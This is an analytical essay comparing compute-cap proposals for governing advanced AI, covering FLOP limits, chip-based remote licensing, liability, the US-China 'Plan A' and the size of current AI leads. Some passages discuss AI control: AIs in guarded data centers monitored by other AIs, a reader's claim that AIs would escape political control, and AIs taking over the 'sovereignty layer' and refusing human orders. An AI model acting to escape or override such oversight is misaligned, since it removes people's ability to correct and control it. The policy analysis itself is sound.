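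The counting rule is stricter than the usual practice of adding up the compute from one training run. Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed the final output, going back until a person made a significant change to the input. If a company uses 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model, then trains a small one on its answers with another 10²⁵ FLOP, the small model's total is 8.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Without this rule, a developer could use a model just under the cap to make a second one that appeared to need little compute. Failed experiments that a person discards do not count.

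The rate limit is meant to address the risk that an AI working a hundred times faster than its overseers could act faster than they could follow, even if its training had been modest. The limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second is still high, equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s working on one system. All of the chips at Huawei's Horinger site, running one system together, would fall slightly short of it. A system running at the limit would use up its total allowance of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 116 days, unless a person intervened significantly in the work.

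Companies would have to report any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP or running at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At first they could submit good-faith quarterly estimates. Later, each output would carry a cryptographic certificate of the computation behind it.

Chips would do much of the enforcement. Modern phones already contain hardware that accepts only approved software and lets the owner disable a stolen device, and Aguirre wants similar features in AI chips. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key, which it could use to sign messages. A body called the "governor" could then control the chip from a distance:

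- It could check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. If the reply took a thousandth of a second, the chip would be at most 150 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light.
- It could give each chip a list of other chips it may connect to, which limits the size of a cluster.
- It could license a fixed amount of computation at a time. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop until the governor renewed it.

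Clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission of this kind. Owners could keep their chips where they are, and the governor would see how much computation the chips were doing without seeing the owners' data or models. This would be much less intrusive than MIRI's inspections, but whoever controlled the renewal signal could shut down most large AI systems.

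By default the governor would be the company that sells the chips, which would give Nvidia considerable power over its customers. Aguirre notes that the system could instead require signatures from several governors. If a chip needed permission from any three of five governments, no single government could license it or shut it down alone. Aguirre writes that within a country the system "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation", but considers this preferable to a government taking over the most powerful AI itself.

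### Liability, tool AI and an American pause

Aguirre doubts that a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would prevent AGI capable of severe social disruption, so the plan also needs rules for systems below the cap. These rules depend on a system's autonomy (whether it can take long series of actions without supervision), generality (whether it works across many tasks) and intelligence (whether it performs as well as human experts). A system strong in all three would count as "abnormally dangerous", a category that American law applies to activities such as handling explosives.

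Its developers would then face strict liability, so someone harmed by the system would not have to prove that the developer had been careless. Liability would also be "joint and several", so a victim could claim from any of the companies responsible, which would then divide the bill among themselves. Executives and board members could be personally liable for gross negligence and, in the worst cases, go to prison. A company could avoid the stricter rules by showing that its system was narrow, weak, passive or reliably controllable, or that it used at most a tenth of the compute allowed by the caps.

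This part of the plan spreads enforcement, because judges and injured people could act without waiting for a regulator. But lawsuits take years, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong tool for preventing the largest harms and would follow it with licensing. A national authority would then have to approve the safety plan for any model strong in all three properties before training began. A government could therefore let a favored company build AGI under the cap.

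Aguirre wants the industry to make "tool AI" instead, meaning systems that lack at least one of the three properties or that people can reliably control. One example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which does this better than any person and was trained with about 1/100,000 of the compute used for GPT-4. Aguirre also hopes for general assistants that answer questions but can't act on their own, and for combinations of narrow systems that people can follow step by step.

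In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre argues that AGI would concentrate power far more than the proposed limits would, whether in the companies that own it, in governments, or in the AI itself. The essay also proposes publicly owned and nonprofit developers, payments to people whose data trains the models, and a public fund that holds shares in AI companies. It is more skeptical of open-weight models, which many people see as the natural remedy. It argues that users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and that free alternatives have not ended the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google in operating systems. Restricting open release would leave ordinary users more dependent on licensed suppliers, so preventing concentration would depend more on the other measures.

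An example plan in the appendixes of Keep the Future Human starts with the United States acting alone. The president asks all companies that are based in the country, do business there or use chips manufactured there to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The United States then urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse. Within about a year, companies must register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and chipmakers must add the first hardware controls.

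The condition makes the pause easier for an American president to accept, because it wouldn't commit the country to staying still while China caught up. But it also lets one refusal end the whole arrangement. The request would reach less far abroad than it may appear to, since TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan. It wouldn't cover a Chinese company that used chips from Taiwan or Huawei and did no business in America.

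In the next stage, the United States, China and any other country with advanced chip factories would negotiate an agreement and create an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Members would receive technical help, and other countries would face restrictions on buying advanced chips. The agency would receive reports directly from the chips. The agency and its members would agree on the limits, lowering them if better algorithms required it and raising them if developers could give very strong guarantees of safety.

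### Why a factor of a thousand matters

The four proposals differ in almost every respect that affects power:

| Plan | Limit | Who is exempt | Who enforces it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody in the treaty; MAGIC in the related papers | Member states, then an international agency | The agency may lift it when it can build human-level AI safely |
| *A Narrow Path* | Ban on superintelligence; licenses from 10²⁵ FLOP in the ControlAI brief | GUARD, a single international project | National regulators, then international institutions | After at least 20 years, a phase of controllable transformative AI |
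| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP in total and 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Nobody | National regulators and chip governors, then an international agency | The agency may raise the limits given strong safety guarantees |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Runs that the United States and China both approve | Mainly those two countries | When both agree to end it |

Training DeepSeek-R1, which took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be a crime under both the 2023 draft and MIRI's draft. A developer could repeat that training run without a training license under the ControlAI brief, and without registering it under Aguirre's plan. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would need a license in the ControlAI system. Aguirre's plan would allow it but apply the strictest safety rules if it were autonomous, general and expert enough.

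A low cap narrows the gap between the largest companies and everyone else. If a run at MIRI's ceiling costs about a million dollars, one at 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about a billion at the same price per operation. Only a few companies and governments could pay that, and they would stay ahead of everyone else until computing became much cheaper. They could still overtake one another below the higher limit, whereas a low cap would preserve the lead of companies that already owned stronger models.

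A low cap, however, requires more intrusive enforcement. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP within a year takes at least 32,000 H100s running continuously. A site that large is hard to hide, and few organizations own one. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in a year takes only 32 H100s, which many universities and medium-sized companies have. The enforcer of a low cap must therefore watch far more people, including many who have no interest in superintelligence. MIRI's treaty would equalize developers but require this wider monitoring, whereas Aguirre's higher cap would leave most of society alone but keep the largest companies ahead.

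The high cap lets governments avoid wide surveillance only while the models trained under it are safe for people to run. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines a regime based on MIRI's, would let people keep running existing AI systems because it judges that they are not catastrophically dangerous. If dangerous models did exist, inspectors would have to find and monitor even the small clusters capable of running them. Such models are more likely under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP than under one of 10²⁴, and a single leaked copy could force governments to adopt that surveillance.

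## How would AI 2040: Plan A keep the United States and China level?

Plan A's shared cap would rise until AI matched the best human experts, stay there while researchers worked on safety, and then rise again so that superintelligence arrived around 2040.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, is written as a story. Their previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The new one assumes that the American government makes good decisions, while other governments behave as the writers think they really would, including cheating when it benefits them. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their highlights of an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the writers give something like Plan A a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

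Without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in this story. With one, events run as follows:

| Year | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence |
| Early 2030s | They begin raising a shared ceiling on AI abilities |
| 2032–33 | Economic output grows by about 85% in a year |
| Mid-2030s | Both countries pause at the level of top human experts |
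| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans still have jobs |
| 2040 | Governments give trusted AIs the final say over nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that China would sign because it shares American fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months but notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity and industrial robots, so Beijing may not believe it is losing. Kokotajlo concedes that this would weaken China's reasons to sign, but thinks it would strengthen America's. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* reports another doubt, that China might accept equality but never a deal that locked in an American lead. The deal could therefore happen only if the two countries came out roughly equal.

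### Finding and moving the chips

The two governments would first take joint control of new chips. Alexander thinks they could order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers. Auditors from both countries would work in the factories.

Next, the governments would locate the chips that already exist. Officials could trace most of those outside the largest data centers through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. AI 2040: Plan A estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. That seems optimistic for smuggled chips, which do not appear in honest sales records. To find those, American officials would depend more on Chinese declarations and their own intelligence.

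Finally, owners would move their chips into licensed data centers, which Alexander calls "whitesites", that the other country's auditors could visit. Monitoring equipment would show each government whether the other was training forbidden models, so neither would have to trust the other's word. Alexander estimates that engineers need one or two years to get the equipment ready. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that it would cost several billion dollars initially, then add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

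MIRI proposes the same confinement for a different purpose. Its inspectors would make sure that nobody exceeded a fixed limit, whereas the auditors at whitesites would let both countries keep advancing without either secretly getting ahead.

### A ceiling that moves

Alexander describes Plan A's limit as a "moving capabilities ceiling". It would limit what an AI can do, and the United States and China would raise it together, at the same rate. Existing companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, would keep training and selling models, which people everywhere could use.

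Officials would have to judge what a model can do, as with the bans in *A Narrow Path*, which makes this ceiling harder to enforce than a FLOP limit. If American tests placed a Chinese model just above the ceiling and Chinese tests placed it just below, the two governments would have to negotiate.

The pause in the mid-2030s would come at a level that Rodriguez and Cox call "top-expert-dominating AI". *AI 2040: Plan A* chooses this level because such systems would still be similar enough to today's that current methods of making them behave might mostly work. If those methods failed, the AIs would be inside guarded data centers, where AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander says these precautions would not contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan stops short of one.

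During the pause, the AIs would work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve it in a decade, but thinks a billion trustworthy AIs, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, might do it in a few years. Some readers think the pause is unrealistic. One argued, in the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, that millions of brilliant AIs would escape any political control long before 2040. A co-author replied that all AI research on legal chips would be regulated and public, and estimated about a 10% chance that a secret project would reach the same level by 2040. This reply mostly addresses people breaking the rules, rather than AIs escaping control.

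### Publishing the research

A company can lead because it has more chips or because it knows something its rivals don't. Plan A would remove the second advantage by requiring AI developers to publish their research. According to 80,000 Hours, they would have to disclose model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, among other things. Data centers that serve customers would stay private. Kokotajlo expects other companies to catch up almost automatically if nobody may race ahead and everyone can read about the leaders' methods. The AI Futures Project hopes dozens of companies around the world would reach the frontier.

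MIRI's treaty would ban much of this publication. If somebody discovered a way to train AI with much less compute, Plan A would let everyone learn of it, including anyone with hidden chips. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers would probably find and publish a method for building superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted security clearances and criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge. Kokotajlo answered that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is, though he was open to them if governments had the will.

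Plan A tries to slow the discovery of better algorithms so that most progress comes from adding chips. A secret project can copy a published idea but not a data center. Requiring companies to publish their research might help slow discovery, since a company gains less from an invention it has to share. It might also speed discovery up, because researchers like to publish and the first company to use a new method still gets a head start. According to another participant in the discussion, Dean has accepted that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

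One reader imagined how that could go wrong. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a technique that seems only to make its AI more pleasant to use. Some academics suspect it also makes the AI smarter, but the American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time officials in the two countries have discussed it, European and American companies have copied the technique. The reader thought such regulation would at best halve the speed of progress and would benefit the countries most willing to bend the rules. That is a serious problem for a plan meant to keep rivals level, because a strict regulator would hold back its own companies.

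### Equal growth

Two countries with equally good AI would still be unequal if one had far more chips, because it could run more copies. In the scenario, AIs and robots do most of the work, so a difference in growth soon becomes a difference in power. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. The American economy is multiplied by 2.5 each year and the Chinese economy by 2, so America's relative size increases by a factor of 1.25 a year:

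1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3

If the two economies started out equal, America's would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years, and Alexander thinks the United States could then easily crush China.

Under the plan, governments would limit growth to one doubling a year. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, they would auction a limited number of permits for new compute and robots. The money would pay for a citizens' dividend, which rises in the scenario from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for steep falls in prices. The fastest growth would happen in special economic zones that all the countries could monitor.

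If both economies grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. If America's economy were one and a half times the size of China's when the limit began, it would still be one and a half times the size ten years later. The scenario therefore includes some rebalancing, for example in each country's share of the robots. How much of America's lead to give up would be one of the hardest things for an American president to negotiate.

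### Mutually assured compute destruction

Compute would keep accumulating while the deal lasted. Kokotajlo thinks that if the deal collapsed after several years, both countries might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when they signed, so a renewed race would be much faster than the one they had avoided. A fixed cap would largely prevent this.

AI 2040: Plan A proposes that each country be able to destroy the chips the other has added since the deal began. Each could hold a remote off-switch for the other's new chips, or the new data centers could be built where the rival could easily attack them. If one country destroyed the other's chips, the other would retaliate in kind. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine under which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

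A collapse would then return both countries to roughly the compute they had at the start. If the total had grown tenfold, they would lose 90% of it, and if it had grown a hundredfold, 99%. But they would keep everything they had learned, so they would race with better algorithms than before.

Using the switches would also do more economic harm every year. By 2037 AIs would be doing most of the work and the dividend would be tied to the supply of compute, so a government that destroyed its rival's chips would soon cost its own citizens most of their income. Both governments would therefore have a strong reason to keep the deal, and each would also have power over the other's whole economy.

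*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* and its author's later comments object that a government could use this hold for purposes unrelated to AI. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, Beijing might gain by destroying both countries' chips, and could threaten to do so in a dispute over trade or Taiwan. Chinese leaders might fear that an unstable American president would use the switch on impulse. Each government would foresee these risks before signing and might refuse.

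The same critic points out that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear warning. Radar can detect missiles in flight, and each side knows that the other can detect them. By contrast, the sign of a dangerous advance in AI might be a disputed expert opinion. Some violations would be obvious, such as China expelling the American auditors. But if the two governments disagreed about whether a new training method was dangerous, one might destroy the other's chips over a false alarm, or hesitate until it was too late.

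Kokotajlo replied to an earlier version of the objection, that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. He said his team had debated how much structure to impose and thought the loose version was best, though they would gladly adopt a better one. He also argued that public research and mutual deterrence would be a big improvement on the present, even if governments had to handle each dispute as it came. In his interview, he compared the arrangement to the American and Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when officials from two hostile countries were constantly in touch.

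Frequent contact might well prevent a misunderstanding, but it would do little to stop a government that expected to gain from using the switch. The best defense against such a government is for both countries to depend on AI chips about equally, because a threat to ruin both economies is hard to believe when it would hurt the country making it just as much. But Plan A has no rule that would keep their dependence equal.

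### Why the plan has a deadline

MIRI's halt could last indefinitely, but the authors of Plan A want to finish within a decade or two. Alexander gives four reasons, the last of which is his own:

- The deal may fall apart, as arms control agreements often have.
- A country could hide the 1.5% of chips that inspectors had missed and use them to develop military AI, which the authors think would take more than a decade to become decisive.
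- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a dangerous AI that needs a city-sized data center today might one day need only a university's computers.
- Delay prolongs the danger from things that advanced AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

AI 2040: Plan A puts the chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at 48%, according to Friedman. That leaves a 52% chance that it survives the first decade intact. If the risk stayed the same in the second decade, the chance of the deal lasting twenty years intact would be 0.52 × 0.52, or about 27%.

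The third reason bears most directly on the concentration of power. To keep a ban working as training became cheaper, governments would have to monitor ever smaller computers or hold back technology in general, and Alexander wants to avoid measures that look authoritarian. The deadline is partly a way to finish before such measures become necessary. Supporters of a full shutdown, which AI 2040 calls Plan S, would rather destroy the chip factories and wait much longer.

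Rodriguez and Cox note that the pause could continue past the deadline, indefinitely, if alignment remained unsolved. Both countries would then face the risks they had hoped to avoid. Kokotajlo expects the world to fail to solve alignment in time, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments carried out Plan A.

### Who would hold power

Many companies could build AI up to the ceiling while remaining separate businesses, and no laboratory like MAGIC or GUARD would have the right to exceed it. But a newcomer would still need permits for its chips, a place in a licensed data center and its own government's approval. The plan would also ban new advanced open-weight models. Kokotajlo has said the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban, although he thinks open models would probably lead to terrorists engineering pandemics eventually.

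Each country would regulate its own companies, with no world regulator above it. If the United States and China disagreed, their leaders would have to bargain. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on "continual learning", which would let an AI keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think it is safe. American regulators want to ban it because an AI could acquire abilities that their pre-release tests had never examined. The American president and Xi Jinping argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban on condition that the United States adopts one too. Other countries could take part in the public argument, but the outcome would depend on bargaining power.

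The power to inspect would be spread more widely than in MIRI's treaty, because anyone could read the published research. In the 2031 episode, companies and nonprofits around the world notice the Chinese result. This openness would make it harder for an official to hide a danger or let a favored company break the rules. But the monitoring equipment might also let governments see what people ask AIs to do, which is the main worry of critics concerned with surveillance.

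The United States and China would largely control the use of force, because they could destroy each other's chips. Under MIRI's draft, Portugal could use force against a dangerous project, at least on paper, but it would have no such power under Plan A.

Around 2040, governments would give up part of this power. Alexander writes that people would let AIs take over the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes control of nuclear weapons, once they were very certain the AIs were aligned. The American president and the Chinese leader would still make everyday decisions, but an AI could refuse an order to launch missiles during a coup. The balance between the two countries would then depend on the values people had given the AIs. Alexander expects each country to choose its AIs' values or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and expects the AIs to settle any conflicts by bargaining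 in ways people could not follow. The AIs would also advise on when to build superintelligence. In the scenario they start building it soon after the handover, but Alexander would let them wait until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure it was safe.

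## Would a cap stop anyone from gaining a decisive lead?

Supporters of a compute cap argue that it would spread power by denying everyone a decisive lead. Their argument has four steps:

- AI systems will do more and more of the research that improves AI, so progress will speed up.
- A lead of a few months could then become decisive.
- Very few people would control the AI that gave them this lead.
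- If nobody may train past a common limit, nobody can gain the lead, and there is little reason to race for it.

### How a few months could become decisive

If the amount of useful work a country gets from AI doubles every year, a country seven months ahead of another gets 2^(7/12), or about 1.5 times, as much work from its AI. The ratio stays at 1.5 as long as both keep doubling at that rate. But if AI takes over the research and both countries start doubling every month, the same seven-month gap becomes a factor of 2⁷, or 128, and the follower can no longer compete.

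Researchers call this kind of runaway acceleration an intelligence explosion. In its note *AGI and World Government* (2026), Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that the first project to build AGI could automate 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. That project would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned one. Forethought presents this as a possibility that depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the explosion is. It also describes a less dramatic outcome, in which competitors soon catch up and governments cope.

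Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it brought a sudden jump in military power and stopped a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. If AI improved gradually, other states could build their own, steal the leader's work or attack its data centers before the lead became decisive.

Power could also shift slowly. In the growth example from Astral Codex Ten, a country growing by 150% a year becomes about nine times larger relative to one growing by 100% within ten years, without any breakthrough. Katzke and Futerman think a country is less likely to gain a decisive advantage this way, because the country falling behind would see it coming and intervene. But that intervention might be sabotage or war, so both countries would still have a reason to agree on their growth rates in advance.

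Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good AI. The speedup, roughly the square root of the compute advantage, is less than proportional because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. At that speed, the American company would do a year's worth of its rival's research in a little over six months, so the rival would fall almost six months further behind every year.

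### How few people would control it

Scher and colleagues guess, without giving a calculation, that 1 to 10 people would have the final say if a private company, perhaps working with government agencies, built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners. If the superintelligence did not obey them, the number would be zero.

Forethought's account of company governance makes the guess plausible. Somebody has to decide what rules an AI follows and who settles unclear cases. If the AI answered to the chief executive, that person could become an autocrat. If it answered to the board, the chief executive might outwit the directors, make a deal with them or start ignoring them. Even a board that kept control would represent the largest shareholders, who are a small part of society.

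Forethought also gives a reason to doubt that the few would be company executives. A company's government has far more force, can monitor the company and can take it over. Katzke and Futerman point out that the winners might then be a project leader or one part of the national security establishment. An AI that could defeat foreign armies would give those people the same advantage over their fellow citizens, making a coup much easier. Nationalizing the project might therefore replace one small group with another, especially if officials had built the AI in secret and in a hurry.

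Someone can fear this outcome without wanting a cap. Forethought suggests that a coalition of democracies should run the first AGI project under a temporary agreement. It reasons that replacing one ruler with a government representing 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 10⁸, while extending representation to all 8 billion people multiplies it by a further factor of less than 100. The coalition would then hold the decisive lead that a cap is supposed to prevent.

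### Would a cap remove the prize?

A government may build superintelligence despite its dangers if it fears a rival's superintelligence more. Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China will build one, which they expect to end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. They consider those outcomes equally bad, so they build. A cap with good inspections could change their minds by cutting the chance that China builds one to below 10%.

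Katzke and Futerman model this as a trust dilemma, a game in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back:

Value of holding back = 10*p*

Value of racing = 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Holding back is better when 10*p* > 1 + *p*, or *p* > 1/9. On these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees even a 12% chance that its rival will.

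The result depends on the low score for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman think a lone racer would risk a preventive attack, a loss of control and the end of its own democracy. A leader who expected to escape all three might value winning alone at 12 points. Racing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, even with inspections. Some people near the frontier seem to value a lead highly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has urged policymakers to "lock in" the American lead by tightening controls on chips and making American models harder to copy.

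A cap would also raise the reward for cheating, because a successful secret project would have no competitors close behind it. The cap would have to cover nearly everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Preventing anyone from gaining a decisive lead would therefore require the kind of worldwide enforcer that critics fear.

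### How large the leads are in late 2026

The gap between American and Chinese models looks tiny or substantial depending on how analysts measure it. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in the summer, down from 10–15% over the previous year.

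Other analysts measure the gap in time. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Dan Wang gives a range of six to nine months in *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency in November 2026.

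These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a seven-month gap can also be a 5% gap. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven months of progress amounts to about 8 points. That is about 5% of the 152 scored by GPT-5.2, a leading model from December 2025.

The lead has not grown by the six months a year that Parrack's estimate of research speed would imply if the followers worked alone. That estimate applies to a time when AI does much of the research, which was not true for most of the period since 2023. The followers also have help, since Chinese companies can read published research and practice distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They also use their chips efficiently, as Epoch AI notes of DeepSeek, which came close to OpenAI with a fraction of the training compute.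 The help may shrink, however. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that the lag could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

The ranking of the American companies changes often. On Epoch's index, OpenAI was nearly six months behind the frontier trend in September 2024 and slightly ahead of it that December. A smaller company can also catch up in spending. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has been growing more slowly, at threefold a year. No company has an obviously decisive lead over the others, at least among the models outsiders can test.

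The gap in chips is much wider. Parrack puts the American advantage over China in total AI compute at about nine to one, and Wang at about seven to one. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger, one of the biggest AI data centers in China, has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents (range 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

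Huawei is also unlikely to close the gap soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that it will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is slower. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that a country so far behind in chips can still be close in models because export controls can hardly prevent an individual training run, though they can limit how much AI a whole economy can use.

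### Equal models, unequal numbers of copies

A low training cap would make that difference in chips almost irrelevant to new models. Horinger can perform about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second in 8-bit numbers. At half speed, it would reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in three and a half hours. Colossus 2 would take 15 minutes, but the cap would keep its extra chips from making the American model any bigger.

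Under Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the difference would matter more. On the same assumptions, Colossus 2 would take 10 days to reach the limit and Horinger almost five months, so the American company could attempt 14 runs for every Chinese one and keep the best.

More chips also let a country run more copies of the finished model. If both countries have equally good AI, the United States could run about nine times as many copies as China. Parrack describes these copies as workers, and says there would be enough to set several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker and still outnumber China's AIs everywhere else. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* similarly argued in 2025 that Americans were worrying too much about the two countries having equally good models and too little about total compute.

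A limit on research could widen the gap in how many copies of AI each country can run. Say China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, and each uses 0.5 units for research. The United States then has 8.5 units left for running AI and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 in total compute. Parrack uses this calculation to show that Americans could slow down and still keep their lead, but Chinese negotiators could use it to show that equal research would leave them far behind.

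Counting operations may understate the difference as well. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. If newer chips account for much of the extra growth, a country cut off from them by export controls would lose more than its share of FLOP suggests.

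Whether nine times as many copies would be decisive depends on what each copy can do. Nine times as many AI customer-service assistants would make a country richer without threatening anyone, but if the AIs matched the best human scientists, they might invent something in a few years that defeated a nuclear deterrent. The problem is worst for a plan that lets AI become very capable. Plan A does, so it limits each country's growth and redistributes some of the robots. MIRI's draft could limit the world's yearly output of chips, but it would leave existing chips with their owners, which would preserve most of the American advantage. Aguirre would limit how fast any one system runs, but a country with more chips could still run more systems.

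A cap on training can thus prevent a lead in the quality of AI but still allow a large lead in quantity. Supporters of a cap could reply that quantity is easier for a rival to see and slower to change. Satellite images would show Beijing a new site the size of Colossus 2 during construction, while an algorithm developed in secret might surprise it.

### Models that already exceed the limit

The plans also differ on models that developers finished before the cap:

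| Plan | What happens to models already above the limit | Could a newcomer match them? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | They stay in use, with up to 10²³ FLOP of further training | Not by lawful training, without an exemption |
| *A Narrow Path* and the ControlAI brief | The regulator could shut any of them down, and four bans apply whatever their size | Yes, with a license |
| Aguirre | Read literally, their owners would have to stop using them, because the limit counts the training behind every output | No, but nobody else could use them either |
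| Plan A | Companies keep selling them | Yes, as the shared ceiling rises |

MIRI's rule gives incumbents the clearest advantage. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute to train as the rule's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability threefold a year. At that rate, a newcomer limited to the ceiling would need nearly six years to match Grok 4. But the agreement would ban much of the research that produces such progress, so the newcomer might never match it.

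Open-weight models would reduce the advantage considerably. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have been about four months behind the best closed models. The gap averaged 8 points on Epoch's index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Under MIRI's draft, a newcomer could adapt the best open model from the day the halt began. Its product would be somewhat worse than the leading companies', and it would need enough chips to serve many customers.

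Today a four-month lead disappears unless the leader keeps working, but an indefinite halt would preserve it. The leading companies could also have better, unreleased models. Parrack says that OpenAI cancelled a release in 2026 over safety concerns. Read literally, MIRI's exemption for existing models would let OpenAI keep that model, so a treaty signed now would need a rule for models their own developers consider too dangerous to release.

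Aguirre's rule gives old models no special privileges, but it takes working products away from their users, and this loss grows with every model that passes the limit.

### If no lead is decisive

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise behind the rest of this section, that a lead in AI could be decisive. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because companies, hospitals and armies take a long time to reorganize around a new technology, however good it is. On this view, a company with the best model has a head start in that long process but cannot use it to overpower the world.

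If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, there is no decisive lead for a cap to prevent, but the cap would still have drawbacks. Fewer companies would be able to build strong models, so a flaw or an abuse at one of them would affect everyone who had no alternative. Officials would gain new powers to license and inspect in order to prevent a danger that did not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, for example by improving its defenses against cyberattacks, and keep AI development widely spread.

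Katzke and Futerman partly agree. They write that if AI spread through economies as gradually as the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep rough military parity with the leader. The two pairs of authors disagree mainly about how likely a sudden jump is.

The Chinese AI industry is the best example of what a cap might destroy for little gain. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese ones that take turns in the lead. Many of these Chinese companies became serious competitors within a few years, and a cap below the compute used for the leading models would prevent others from doing the same.

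But concentration is growing without a cap. Five companies' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also roughly estimates that three specialized AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together had under 4 million of the about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Even if AI is a normal technology, five companies could come to dominate it. A cap would be a poor remedy for that, because competition law or public ownership of some computing capacity would address it more directly and without inspectors in foreign data centers.

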